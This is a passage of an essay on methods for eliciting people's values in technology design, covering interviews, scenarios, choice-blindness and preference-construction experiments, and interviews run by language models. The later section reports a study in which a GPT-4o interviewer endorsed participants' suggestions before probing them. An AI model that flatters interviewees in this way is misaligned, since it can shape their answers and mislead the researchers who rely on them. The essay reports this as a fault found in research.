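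The labels participants wrote themselves were less reliable. Some wrote "fun" or "proud", but two found it so hard to think of a single word that they wrote whole sentences. One label, "calm", belonged to a picture of a laptop on a dinner table, a connection nobody else could have guessed. Four of the six participants also found the questionnaire difficult. One woman often recognised herself in the first sentence of a description but not in the next.

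To compare the methods, the researchers had to assign everything people said to one of the questionnaire's ten values, and how well the methods agreed depends partly on those choices. For instance, they counted "work-life balance" as self-direction, but for a father who wants to be home when his children are awake, it might belong with benevolence, the value of caring for the people close to you.

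Six people are too few to show which method is better, and Pommeranz and colleagues didn't claim to have shown this. They concluded that people differ in how they express themselves best and that designers should combine methods. They proposed a phone app in which stakeholders would record what matters to them as it happens, and a website where they would discuss the material with designers. The app was intended first for direct stakeholders. Pommeranz and colleagues pointed out that indirect stakeholders may see no reason to put effort into a technology they won't use. This is a serious difficulty for any method that takes a week. The passer-by in the plaza, for example, may give an interviewer 20 minutes but is unlikely to keep a photo diary about a screen that someone else uses.

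### Three ethical theories

Researchers have also compared different questions while keeping the format the same. Critics of value sensitive design complain that it can't distinguish moral values from preferences. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann investigated whether ethical theories could help. They had 71 young IT professionals, all master's students, each think about one of three products: a smart teddy bear, an app for bicycle couriers, or a real telemedicine service that connected patients with doctors by video.

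Every student applied three theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, virtue ethics is concerned with good character, and deontology with duties. The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 were about values or virtues:

| Theory | What the students had to consider | Ideas | Different values and virtues | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | All thinkable consequences of widespread use | 583 | 78 | Instrumental values, such as ease of use (47.3%) |
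| Virtue ethics | Effects on people's character | 386 | 79 | Virtues, such as honesty (66.3%) |
| Deontology | Personal maxims that the technology would foster or harm | 295 | 74 | Intrinsic values, such as equality (56.9%) |

Utilitarianism produced by far the most ideas, but many of them were familiar ones like health, privacy and productivity. The students who thought about character raised ideas that seldom come up in debates about technology. For example, a child who always has a talking bear for company might become less brave, and doctors might become more considerate through long video calls.

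Some of these differences follow from the questions. People asked to name virtues will mostly name virtues, and people asked for "all the thinkable consequences" are likely to list more than people asked about their own maxims. Deontology also came last, when the students may have been tired or felt that they had already made their best points. More interestingly, each theory produced nearly the same number of different values, although the number of ideas differed, and the extra utilitarian ideas were largely repetitions.

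Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that designers should use all three theories. Their results support the weaker claim that a team will think of more if it considers a product from several angles, but don't show that those angles have to be philosophical, because the study had no comparison group that just made three lists of harms and benefits.

Whichever theory they used, the students also found few purely social or environmental values. About half of their ideas concerned individual values, and only around a tenth concerned purely social ones. The only environmental value they found was a greener city thanks to bicycle couriers, and nobody mentioned the waste from discarded electronic teddy bears. A short question about the environment would probably have helped them find more environmental values than a fourth theory would.

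Bednar and Spiekermann call the exercise value elicitation, but the students were mainly working out what other people would care about. No child, courier or patient took part. The results therefore show what a design team can think of before it talks to anyone, which is useful for preparing interviews. For example, the team could ask parents whether they share the students' concern about the courage of a child with a talking bear.

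### How often researchers ask

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviewed 219 papers to examine how projects had used the approach between 1996 and 2016. Of these papers, 106 did not carry out any of the approach's three kinds of investigation (conceptual, empirical and technical), 63 only analysed the meaning of values, 22 dealt with methods, and 11 proposed extensions of the approach. Only 17, about 8%, developed a technology using all three kinds of investigation together.

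Only 8% of the papers cover the whole process, from defining a value to designing for it. Researchers also talked to stakeholders in studies that are not among these 17, including the Seattle phone study and the study of heart implants.

Of the 17 projects, three relied on semi-structured interviews, three on surveys, and four on both. The other seven used more creative formats, such as prototypes, workshops and, in two cases, value scenarios. None of the seven was put in this group because it used drawings. The categories are rough, since one of the two scenario projects, the study of parents and teenagers, also relied on interviews.

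In seven projects, the technical work came before the empirical work, so people gave their views on a design that already existed in some form. By then, designers may be reluctant to make large changes. If a team has time for only one round, Winkler and Spiekermann recommend talking to stakeholders before starting on the technology.

All 17 papers proposed technical measures to support the values in question. In 11 of them, the researchers matched values to features of existing technology, such as encryption for security, and relied mostly on their own background knowledge. The stakeholders' answers sometimes influenced the choice of features, but it is often hard to see how an answer led to a feature. Seven papers acknowledged that values might conflict, but only one offered a structured method for dealing with these conflicts, the value dams and flows that the implant researchers also used.

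Only four projects, including the browser cookie project, reported going back and forth between the kinds of investigation. Winkler and Spiekermann could count only what researchers reported, so they may have missed teams that revised their work in the same way but left this out of a short paper. Only 11 of the 17 projects described their empirical methods well enough for somebody else to repeat them.

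Turning a proposed measure into a product that people use also takes much more work. Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen subtitled their 2023 review of almost three decades of value sensitive design *What happened to the technical investigations?* *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* reports that the methodologies designers use in practice have adopted little of the approach, though they have moved closer to it in recent years.

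Participatory design, an older tradition in which stakeholders help to make the design, may do better at keeping them involved. In *Participatory Design*, Wacnik, Daly and Verma (2024) reviewed 88 articles and found that stakeholders took part in several stages of the process in 65 of them. But close involvement defines participatory design, so researchers who talked to people only once would be less likely to call their work participatory design.

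### A randomised comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned people to write a story, make a drawing or give an interview and then checked the results against an independent measure of success. In the Seattle study, every participant did every task. Pommeranz and colleagues could see where their methods gave different results but could not tell which were right.

Researchers could run such a trial on a planned monitor for older people's homes. They would randomly assign participants to a story, a marked floor plan or an interview, and give each person the same amount of time. All three tasks would have to cover the same subject, or the trial would repeat the problem with the Seattle maps. Someone would then rewrite each result as plain statements, such as "she doesn't want her son to know who visits", so that the judges couldn't tell which method had produced them.

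The hardest part is choosing how to measure success. Counting the values that each method brings up would favour whichever one gets people to talk the most, as the 583 utilitarian ideas illustrate. The researchers could instead install working monitors in other homes for six months, record when and why people switched them off, and see which method had best predicted the reasons. This would still miss some important objections, because an older woman might hate the monitor but leave it on because her son insists.

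Researchers could also give the material from each method to several design teams, then have a new group of older people choose among the finished designs without knowing where they came from. That would measure what designers ultimately care about, but a talented team could make a poor method look good, so each method would need quite a few teams.

The number of participants is less of an obstacle. If 50% of the people in one method's group raised a certain objection and 70% in another's did, researchers would need about 90 people per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 minutes each, 90 interviews take 30 hours, and the plaza researchers carried out 120.

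## Experiments on whether people report values or form them when asked

A trial like this would assume that participants already have views for the methods to uncover. But an older woman who has never thought about having a monitor in her home may have no view of it until somebody asks. The story, the floor plan and the interview might then each lead her to form a different view, and none of these views would be wrong.

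The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks people often form their values in the course of answering when a decision is important, complex and unfamiliar, as with a career, an operation or the protection of a wetland. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) illustrates this with a joke about three umpires calling pitches in baseball. Slovic compares people making such decisions to the umpire who says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The other two, who say they call pitches as they see them or as they are, both assume that there is something to report.

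In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff wrote that people are more likely to have an answer ready when they know the subject from experience, have heard others discuss it, face few consequences and don't have to weigh one of their roles against another. By these criteria, the woman probably has a settled view on whether her son may open her letters, but is much less likely to have one on whether software may tell him that the same visitor came twice this week.

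This is awkward for value sensitive design, since designers ask people about a technology before they have any experience of it. But people with no view of a monitor may still have values that bear on it. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people build specific preferences from more basic values. The woman may have cared about her independence for decades and still need a few minutes to work out what it implies for a camera in the hall.

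### Bets, road deaths and clean air

The best-known evidence for construction comes from gambling. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- *Safe bet*: an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24.
- *Long shot*: a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

On average, both bets win the same amount:

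(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% asked more for the long shot, as did 87% of the people who had chosen the safe bet. Slovic explains that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by testing thirteen possible objections, but people still chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Other researchers eventually eliminated these reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are missing from an interview about a planned technology.

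People show similar reversals on public issues. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and judging by their figures, only 4% would have chosen that programme. In another experiment, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic suggests that people look for reasons when they choose, and that the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler than those for wanting a better computer.

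Some evidence also supports the view that people already hold values before they are asked. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged public issues such as the threat to the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said what they would pay, and others rated the issue's importance, their political support or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four measures ranked the 37 issues in much the same order, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. The correlations are based on group averages, so individuals may have been less consistent.

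People may have a stable sense of which losses are worse without having a sum of money in mind for each. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe an earlier experiment in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, yet both groups gave almost the same multiples. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard, which implies a value of about $910,000, and the second rated it at 0.89 times, which implies about $8,900.

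Value-oriented interviews are therefore safer than surveys that ask for a price, because they mainly ask whether something is all right. They are less safe when the interviewer looks for a limit, for example by asking about one camera, then ten, then one on every lamp post. The opening number could influence the limit, just as the standard loss influenced the value of a death. Starting half the interviews with a camera on every lamp post and working down would show how large this influence is.

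### Stockings and the question "Why?"

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't know the reasons for their judgements, although interviewers who ask for reasons expect them to. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people cannot observe the mental process behind a judgement, so they offer whatever explanation sounds plausible.

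Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this interpretation in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). A shopper who works from left to right, and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse, will end up choosing the rightmost pair. If she says that the last pair seemed the best, she is correctly reporting her judgement, even though she has missed what led her to it.

Of the three methods, the value-oriented interview is the most vulnerable to this problem, because much of its evidence consists of answers to "Why?" The explanations people add to stories and sketches have the same weakness. The woman might say she objects to the monitor because of her privacy, when she is upset because it looks like the equipment in the hospital where her husband died.

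But a designer only needs to know what would remove her objection, and he can test that without a complete history of it. If he describes a monitor that sends nothing to anyone and she still doesn't want it, privacy was not the whole reason. The shoppers were also choosing between identical objects, so they had no good reason to prefer one, whereas someone who objects to a stranger watching her has at least one good reason to object.

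### Julie and Mark

In an unpublished study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told about 30 students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then ran out of reasons but did not change their minds. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*, and takes it as a sign that people judge by intuition and find reasons afterwards.

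Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that many of their participants did not believe the siblings would come to no harm, so the interviewer had dismissed a reason these people still held. Once the researchers allowed for such doubts, and for people who think incest wrong in itself, only one of 53 participants was still dumbfounded. But Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that people who accept a reason when a researcher offers it may not have mentioned it themselves, and may not apply it to similar cases. For example, someone who condemns Julie and Mark for risking harm may see nothing wrong with boxing.

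Dumbfounding is only a modest threat to value-oriented interviews, because the interviewers ask for reasons without arguing against them. A coding manual should still have a category for "I can't explain it, but it's wrong", since such an answer may express a firm conviction that the analysis would miss if coders marked it uncodable.

Royzman's reply matters more for value scenarios. If a story says that a company deletes all its recordings after a day, some readers won't believe it, and their objections may seem unreasonable to a researcher who takes the story literally. The researcher should therefore ask readers what they think would happen to the recordings. Sketches are the least affected, because people can shade a room without giving a reason.

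### A survey that reversed its answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to find out whether people would defend opinions they had just rejected. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government should not monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. When participants folded back the first page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed new wording that reversed the meaning of two statements. The ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

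Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers. 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said. Participants caught more reversals when they held a strong opinion on the question, but they still missed 31% of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

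People in such experiments may notice more swaps than they report at the time. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong photograph eight times. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, and had noticed 92% when swaps they identified afterwards were included. Their pupils also widened at swapped photographs that they said nothing about. Nine of the ten people who never objected during the experiment said they had thought the swaps were part of it. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces and did not report 26% of the swaps, either during the experiment or afterwards.

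Silence of this kind probably explains only part of the result from the park. Hall and colleagues also questioned people afterwards, with increasingly strong hints, and this added only about 4% to the corrected answers. The photograph study also didn't test moral opinions, and its eight swaps were more likely to arouse suspicion than the two in the park. How many people object also depends on the set-up. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), participants corrected 12% of the manipulated answers when the researchers used a paper trick, but 41% in a second experiment that used a computer. People are more familiar with computer errors than with answers changing on a paper survey.

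None of this shows that the first answers were wrong, but it does suggest a risk in summarising an interview and asking the participant whether the summary is right. Since people in the park accepted about half of the reversed answers, her "yes" is weak evidence that the researcher has understood her. A wrong summary may even change her mind, because the Choice Blindness Lab, the group behind the survey trick, reports that people adjust their preferences to fit what they believe they chose earlier. It would be safer to ask her to explain her view again in her own words, or to show her two opposite summaries and let her pick. Stories and sketches are probably less prone to this problem, because it would be hard to reverse somebody's own drawing without her noticing.

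### Imagined and real choices

Economists have measured the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies in 2001 and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three when they didn't actually have to pay. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in 2005 and found a median factor of only 1.35, though a few very large gaps raised the average.

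People can also misjudge their own moral choices. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told some participants that five mice would get a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. No mouse was harmed, but the participants didn't know that. Of those who faced real mice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only imagined the choice.

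The gap between what people say about privacy and what they do can harm indirect stakeholders. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker report that researchers asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses, without asking the friends. Students offered a free pizza were less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, however much they had said they cared about privacy.

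All three methods share this problem because they ask about a technology that people have to imagine. In the plaza study, men who sat in front of a working screen were more tolerant than men who only imagined one. A map of a familiar district requires the least imagination, and a value scenario set years from now requires the most.

What people say can be evidence of what they value, even when they act differently. A student who gives away an address for a pizza may regret it the next day, and may still think that nobody should have made the offer. Behaviour is the better guide for designers who want to predict sales, but what people say is more useful for finding out whether they will feel wronged, especially after they have lived with the product.

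### Values that change with the technology

Even a settled and sincere answer can go out of date. de Wildt and Schweizer (2022), in *Exploring value change*, repeat five kinds of value change that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes. The examples for the second and fifth are invented:

- *A new value emerges.* Environmental sustainability became one in the 1980s.
- *Another value becomes relevant to a technology.* Fairness would become relevant to the home monitor if insurers started asking for its data.
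- *A value gains or loses priority.* Safety became more important in nuclear power after accidents.
- *People understand a value differently.* After the "safe cigarette" came out, with a better filter and less nicotine, being healthy could mean smoking safe cigarettes instead of not smoking.
- *People translate a value into different rules.* Hiding a visitor's face may satisfy privacy today but not once software can recognise people by their walk.

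In the cigarette example, the product changed the standard by which people judged it. This adds to the Collingridge dilemma. Designers who ask early may get answers based on values that the technology will later change. If they wait, people may have got used to something they would once have refused.

In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied responses to a technology that had been built but could still be changed. They examined how people expressed new meanings of privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display that Google released to testers in 2013. The commenters had a real object to react to, so they had less to imagine than readers of a value scenario. But people who discuss gadgets online are an unusual sample. Google also stopped selling this version in January 2015, before it could become part of everyday life,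 so the comments cannot show which new meanings would have lasted.

Interviews and sketches record what people think on one day. Value scenarios cover longer periods, but writers tend to give future characters present-day values. In the PlainLetter story, everyone still thinks a chat over the fence is friendlier than a letter. After two years of letters, Ruth's neighbours might find the chat intrusive. A writer could add a character who feels this way and ask readers whether anything has been lost.

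De Wildt and Schweizer describe three ways to prepare for such changes: anticipating them with scenarios, building designs that people can modify, and monitoring values for as long as the technology is in use. They test one scenario method, cross-impact balances, on voice assistants and on organisms with engineered genes that spread through wild populations. Experts score how strongly one development promotes or hinders another, usually from −3 to 3, and an algorithm searches for combinations of developments that reinforce themselves. This can find futures that a storyteller would miss, but the scores are the experts' guesses.

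### Helping people form a view

If people don't already have a view, an interviewer can help them form a good one. Gregory and colleagues write that survey designers should work as architects, helping people build a value they can defend, and "not as archaeologists" looking for one that already exists. They recommend dividing a complex question into parts and first finding out which parts matter to people. For the home monitor, an interviewer would explain what the system could send, to whom and with what result, before asking for a judgement.

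People seem to welcome this kind of help. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums in which members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. Their intuitive judgements often conflicted with the results of a formal model of their values, and they were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that neutral questions and answers are a poor way to elicit ethical values, and recommends more indirect methods that use stories and feelings. That is a good reason to give the woman a scenario or a floor plan before the interview.

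However, anyone who helps a person form a view can also slant it. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic cites, raised this problem about doctors who explain treatments to patients. If the explanation shapes what the patient wants, the doctor should be aware of that and avoid dominating her. An interviewer who works for the monitor's manufacturer has even more reason to be careful, and could let the woman hear from somebody who had a monitor and removed it. Group discussion has a different drawback. According to *Articulation of Plural Values in Deliberative Monetary Valuation*, approaches that stress political legitimacy tend to favour arguments about the public interest, so a woman with a new friend may not mention him in a group.

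In *Values as Hypotheses* (2015), Nassim JafariNaimi, Lisa Nathan and Ian Hargraves argue that a value is a hypothesis about what would improve a situation, and that people find out what it means by acting on it. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they reject the idea that designers should first identify values and then apply them.

Suppose the designers conclude that the woman's privacy requires hiding who visits, so they install a monitor that reports only that somebody is there. After two months she starts switching it off on Thursdays, because her friend always comes that day and her son has noticed the pattern. Her value hasn't changed, but the designers' hypothesis about what it required was wrong.

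This approach suits products that people can switch off. It is much less suitable for a heart implant, because someone could be injured if the hypothesis is wrong. The designers should also write down in advance what would count against their hypothesis. Otherwise they can dismiss contrary evidence, for example by attributing every switched-off monitor to a flat battery.

### Checking the answers

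A design team can look for constructed answers by asking the same people again some weeks later. Cohen's kappa works here too, with the two interviews in place of the two coders. Suppose 40 people judge the monitor twice:

| | Later: all right | Later: not all right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first: all right | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| At first: not all right | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

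Eight of the 40 people change their minds between the two interviews, but the share who accept the monitor stays at 75% because four of the ten who first objected now accept it and four who first accepted it now object. Observed agreement is 32/40 = 0.80 and chance agreement is (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.625, so kappa is only about 0.47. The interviewer should ask the eight what happened in between. Some may have reached a better answer, for example by talking it over with a daughter. Any who can't remember their first answer may never have had a view.

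The team can also vary the framing by telling half the participants that the monitor lets their family know they have company, and the other half that it reports on visitors to their home. The change in wording may affect some participants more than others. Howes and Gifford (2009), in *Stable or dynamic value importance*, sent 276 residents a questionnaire about a realistic environmental conflict. They found that the importance people gave to a value varied with the situation, and that the amount of variation depended on how strongly people already held that value. If the wording changes only some people's answers, those people probably have less settled views.

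The team can also check answers by comparing methods, provided that the scenario, the sketch and the interview cover the same subject. After release, the team can see when people switch the monitor off and ask them why. This also helps because answers given before release are hypothetical and people's values can change.

An answer that fails these checks can still guide the design. If the woman accepts weekly reports in one interview and refuses them in the next, the designers shouldn't set the frequency for her. If she says both times that her son must not run her life, they can let her control the frequency and keep that setting out of his app.

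## Interviews conducted by language models

Repeating interviews and varying their wording takes more time than most design teams have. A language model can interview thousands of people at once, in many languages, and then sort their answers. So far, researchers have mostly used such interviews to ask people about AI.

### How an automated interview works

Like a human interviewer, the model starts with a written guide. For *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) asked university students about a time they got help with their studies and a time they needed help but did not ask for it. The researchers wrote six open questions about each situation and suggested follow-ups. With Anthropic Interviewer, a tool made by the AI company Anthropic, the company's model Claude drafts the guide and researchers edit it.

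During the interview, the model has to respond to what people say. Guven and colleagues divided this work among three copies of one model. One copy checks whether an earlier answer has already covered the next question, another rewords questions to fit what the student has said, and a third writes the follow-ups. If the older woman with the home monitor types that her family may know she has company but not who it is, the third copy might write, "What would bother you about them knowing?"

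A human interviewer does all this in his head. He would also notice if the interviewee hesitated, which a typed interview doesn't record. He learns from one interview to the next, so if three people have mentioned a friend their children don't know about, he will listen for a fourth. The model begins every interview with the same instructions unless the researchers revise them.

This makes the interviews easier to compare, provided the model stays the same. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, were about to interview 571 people in Germany about migration when OpenAI released GPT-5. In tests, the new model went off topic and asked too many follow-ups, so the researchers kept the older GPT-4o, for which they had written their instructions. *SparkMe* (2026) criticises such systems for leaving the model to decide when to pursue a surprising answer and when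 to return to the guide. It proposes an explicit calculation that weighs both against the added length of the interview.

Finally, a model labels the transcripts, as a person would using a coding manual. It can apply predefined categories far faster than people, but somebody still has to choose the categories and check that the model uses them as intended.

### AI and human interviewers

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned students to chat with the AI or with one of two people who had some training in interviewing. Everyone typed in the same chat window, and the students knew whether they were talking to a machine. On the first day the AI repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded its four interviews and revised it. That left 41:

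| | AI interviewer (20 students) | Human interviewer (21 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Average number of questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Average text per student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
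| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected much more text because it asked more questions, often using every follow-up the guide allowed. The differences in the length and specificity of answers could be due to chance, but with so few students, the experiment could also have missed an advantage for the human interviewers of up to 0.7 points on the specificity scale. More text is also a poor measure of success in an interview about values, since a woman who answers 14 questions and mentions her new friend has told the designer more than one who answers 31 and doesn't mention him.

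The comparison put both the human interviewers and the AI at a disadvantage. The humans had to type and could not build trust face to face, and the AI was a small model, much weaker than the best ones of 2026.

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the follow-up questions that a voice interviewer based on GPT-4o asked 15 people at an American university about their use of AI. It used only 21 of its 428 turns to ask for an example or more detail about something the person had just said. Although it was instructed to ask one question at a time, it asked two or more in 66 turns, and people often answered only the first.

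The AI interviewer also agreed with people too readily. When one participant suggested that companies might train employees with AI simulations, it replied that this could speed up learning and improve accuracy, and only then asked about drawbacks. This is a serious fault in research on values, because participants may adopt the interviewer's reasons. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the model brief instructions to see its default behaviour, and newer models may do better. According to Wuttke and colleagues, earlier comparisons show that AI interviewers perform about as well as student interviewers but collect less rich material than experts.

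People may find it easier to discuss embarrassing subjects with a machine than with a person. Five of Zhang's 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as crime and money with an AI as with a person. But comfort doesn't guarantee detailed answers, and one of Zhang's participants "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into every answer.

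People may also tell a chatbot more than they meant to. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, found that this was common in interviews on a sensitive topic. Letting participants revise the transcript afterwards with an AI's help reduced identifying information without making the data worse. A participant who had named a friend, for example, could remove the name before anyone read the transcript.

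In the largest experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the decisions, and they were 12% more likely to offer jobs to applicants the AI had interviewed. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, although technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Few people seem to refuse an AI interviewer when the interview could get them something they want, but a passer-by in the plaza doesn't have a job applicant's strong reason to finish. In the German study, completion rates depended on whether people spoke, typed or chose for themselves.

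*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive topics and for studies in which follow-up questions are not central. Value-oriented interviews depend heavily on follow-up questions, so they are among the harder kinds to automate.

### Anthropic Interviewer

Anthropic (2025) first tried its tool on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork websites. They were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative professions and a general group of 1,000 people from all kinds of jobs. Each typed answers for 10 to 15 minutes. In the general group, 86% said in a survey that AI saved them time, and 69% mentioned in the interviews that colleagues might think less of them for using it. One fact-checker, for example, had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI.

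All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the division at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". They may still have been sincere about wanting control. A musician began a similar admission with "I hate to admit it", which suggests that giving up control bothered them.

Almost all participants (97.6%) rated the conversation at least 5 out of 7. But people can be satisfied with a shallow interview, and *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) rightly treats participants' approval as separate from whether the interviews are as rich as those conducted by humans.

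In December 2025 Anthropic invited people with Claude accounts to a far larger study, with different questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in 70 languages within a week. The interviews took about 12 minutes each, so one human interviewer working full time would have needed about eight years. According to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, the interview began with a question about what people had last used AI for. The other main questions were what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had ever taken a step towards that, and whether anyone could develop AI in ways contrary to their vision or what they valued.

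Claude then sorted the answers. It gave each person a single main wish but as many concerns as they had raised. These were the most common:

| Main wish | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better, more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and well-being | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
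| More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Lack of laws and oversight | 14.7% |

Eighty-one percent of interviewees said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. Concerns varied by region. Surveillance and privacy worried 17% of interviewees in Western Europe but 7% in East Asia, where loss of thinking skills was a more common concern.

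Follow-up questions changed what some of the wishes seemed to mean. Many people first asked for greater productivity, for example through automated email. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia said that, thanks to AI, they had cooked with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

A designer who stopped at the first answer would build a faster email tool. The second answer gives the designer a reason to ask who gets the time it saves. A French freelancer told the interviewer that the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all, because everyone had to run faster. Someone who wants to be home for dinner might prefer a tool that holds back messages after 6 p.m.

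However, the follow-up question also presupposes that efficiency is a means to something else. Few people would reply that they simply like getting through their email. As in the choice between cleaner air and a better computer, some may have mentioned their families because it was the noblest reason they could think of. An interviewer could test this by asking what they did with the last hour AI saved them.

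The interviews also revealed value tensions within individuals. People who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. One student had begun telling Claude things they could not tell their partner, and compared this to an emotional affair. The wording of the questions may have encouraged people to express both sides of a tension, since they first described their vision and then said what would go against it. Anthropic replies that the wording would have affected all the tensions about equally, whereas some were only 1.6 times as common as expected. This is a reasonable point, but a question can affect some topics more than others. Asking half the people about their concerns first would test whether the wording had this effect.

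### A model's portrait of one person

Claude's labels put the 80,508 people in groups, but nobody asked them whether the labels fitted. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) did show people what a model had concluded about them. Their 20 participants were in their twenties, came from the researchers' own networks and described 15 cultural identities. Over about a month, each exchanged messages with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude and behaved like a friend. Its instructions did not mention values, and people talked about work, food, games and whatever else came up.

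Participants also filled in a 57-question version of the Portrait Value Questionnaire, which covers 19 values. A model answered the same questions on their behalf, using only the chats, and explained its answers. In a long interview with a researcher, participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred their own, and five preferred the model's.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the model's answers were identical to people's own 30.1% of the time and within one point 63.6% of the time. Two ratings chosen at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. For the value of developing one's own ideas, the model came within one point 74.6% of the time, but weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.01. Presumably almost everyone rated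 this value highly, so the model could score well without detecting differences between people.

Some participants accepted the model's answers over their own. One realised that she had misread questions about leadership. Another had rated caring for nature highly, while the model rated it low, and she conceded that she did little for the environment. She might still care about it a great deal, so the model's rating may have reflected her habits rather than her values.

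Others objected, especially when the model exaggerated. It rated one man's desire for power over people 5 out of 6 because he liked provoking reactions from the chatbot, but he rated himself 2 and said he was only curious. It inferred that another participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

The model also gave low ratings to values that people hadn't mentioned. One man rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation to give up a value he held. Yun and colleagues warn of the second possibility, which is quite plausible given that the people in the park defended reversed answers.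 The researchers could have asked him the question again a month later, without the explanation.

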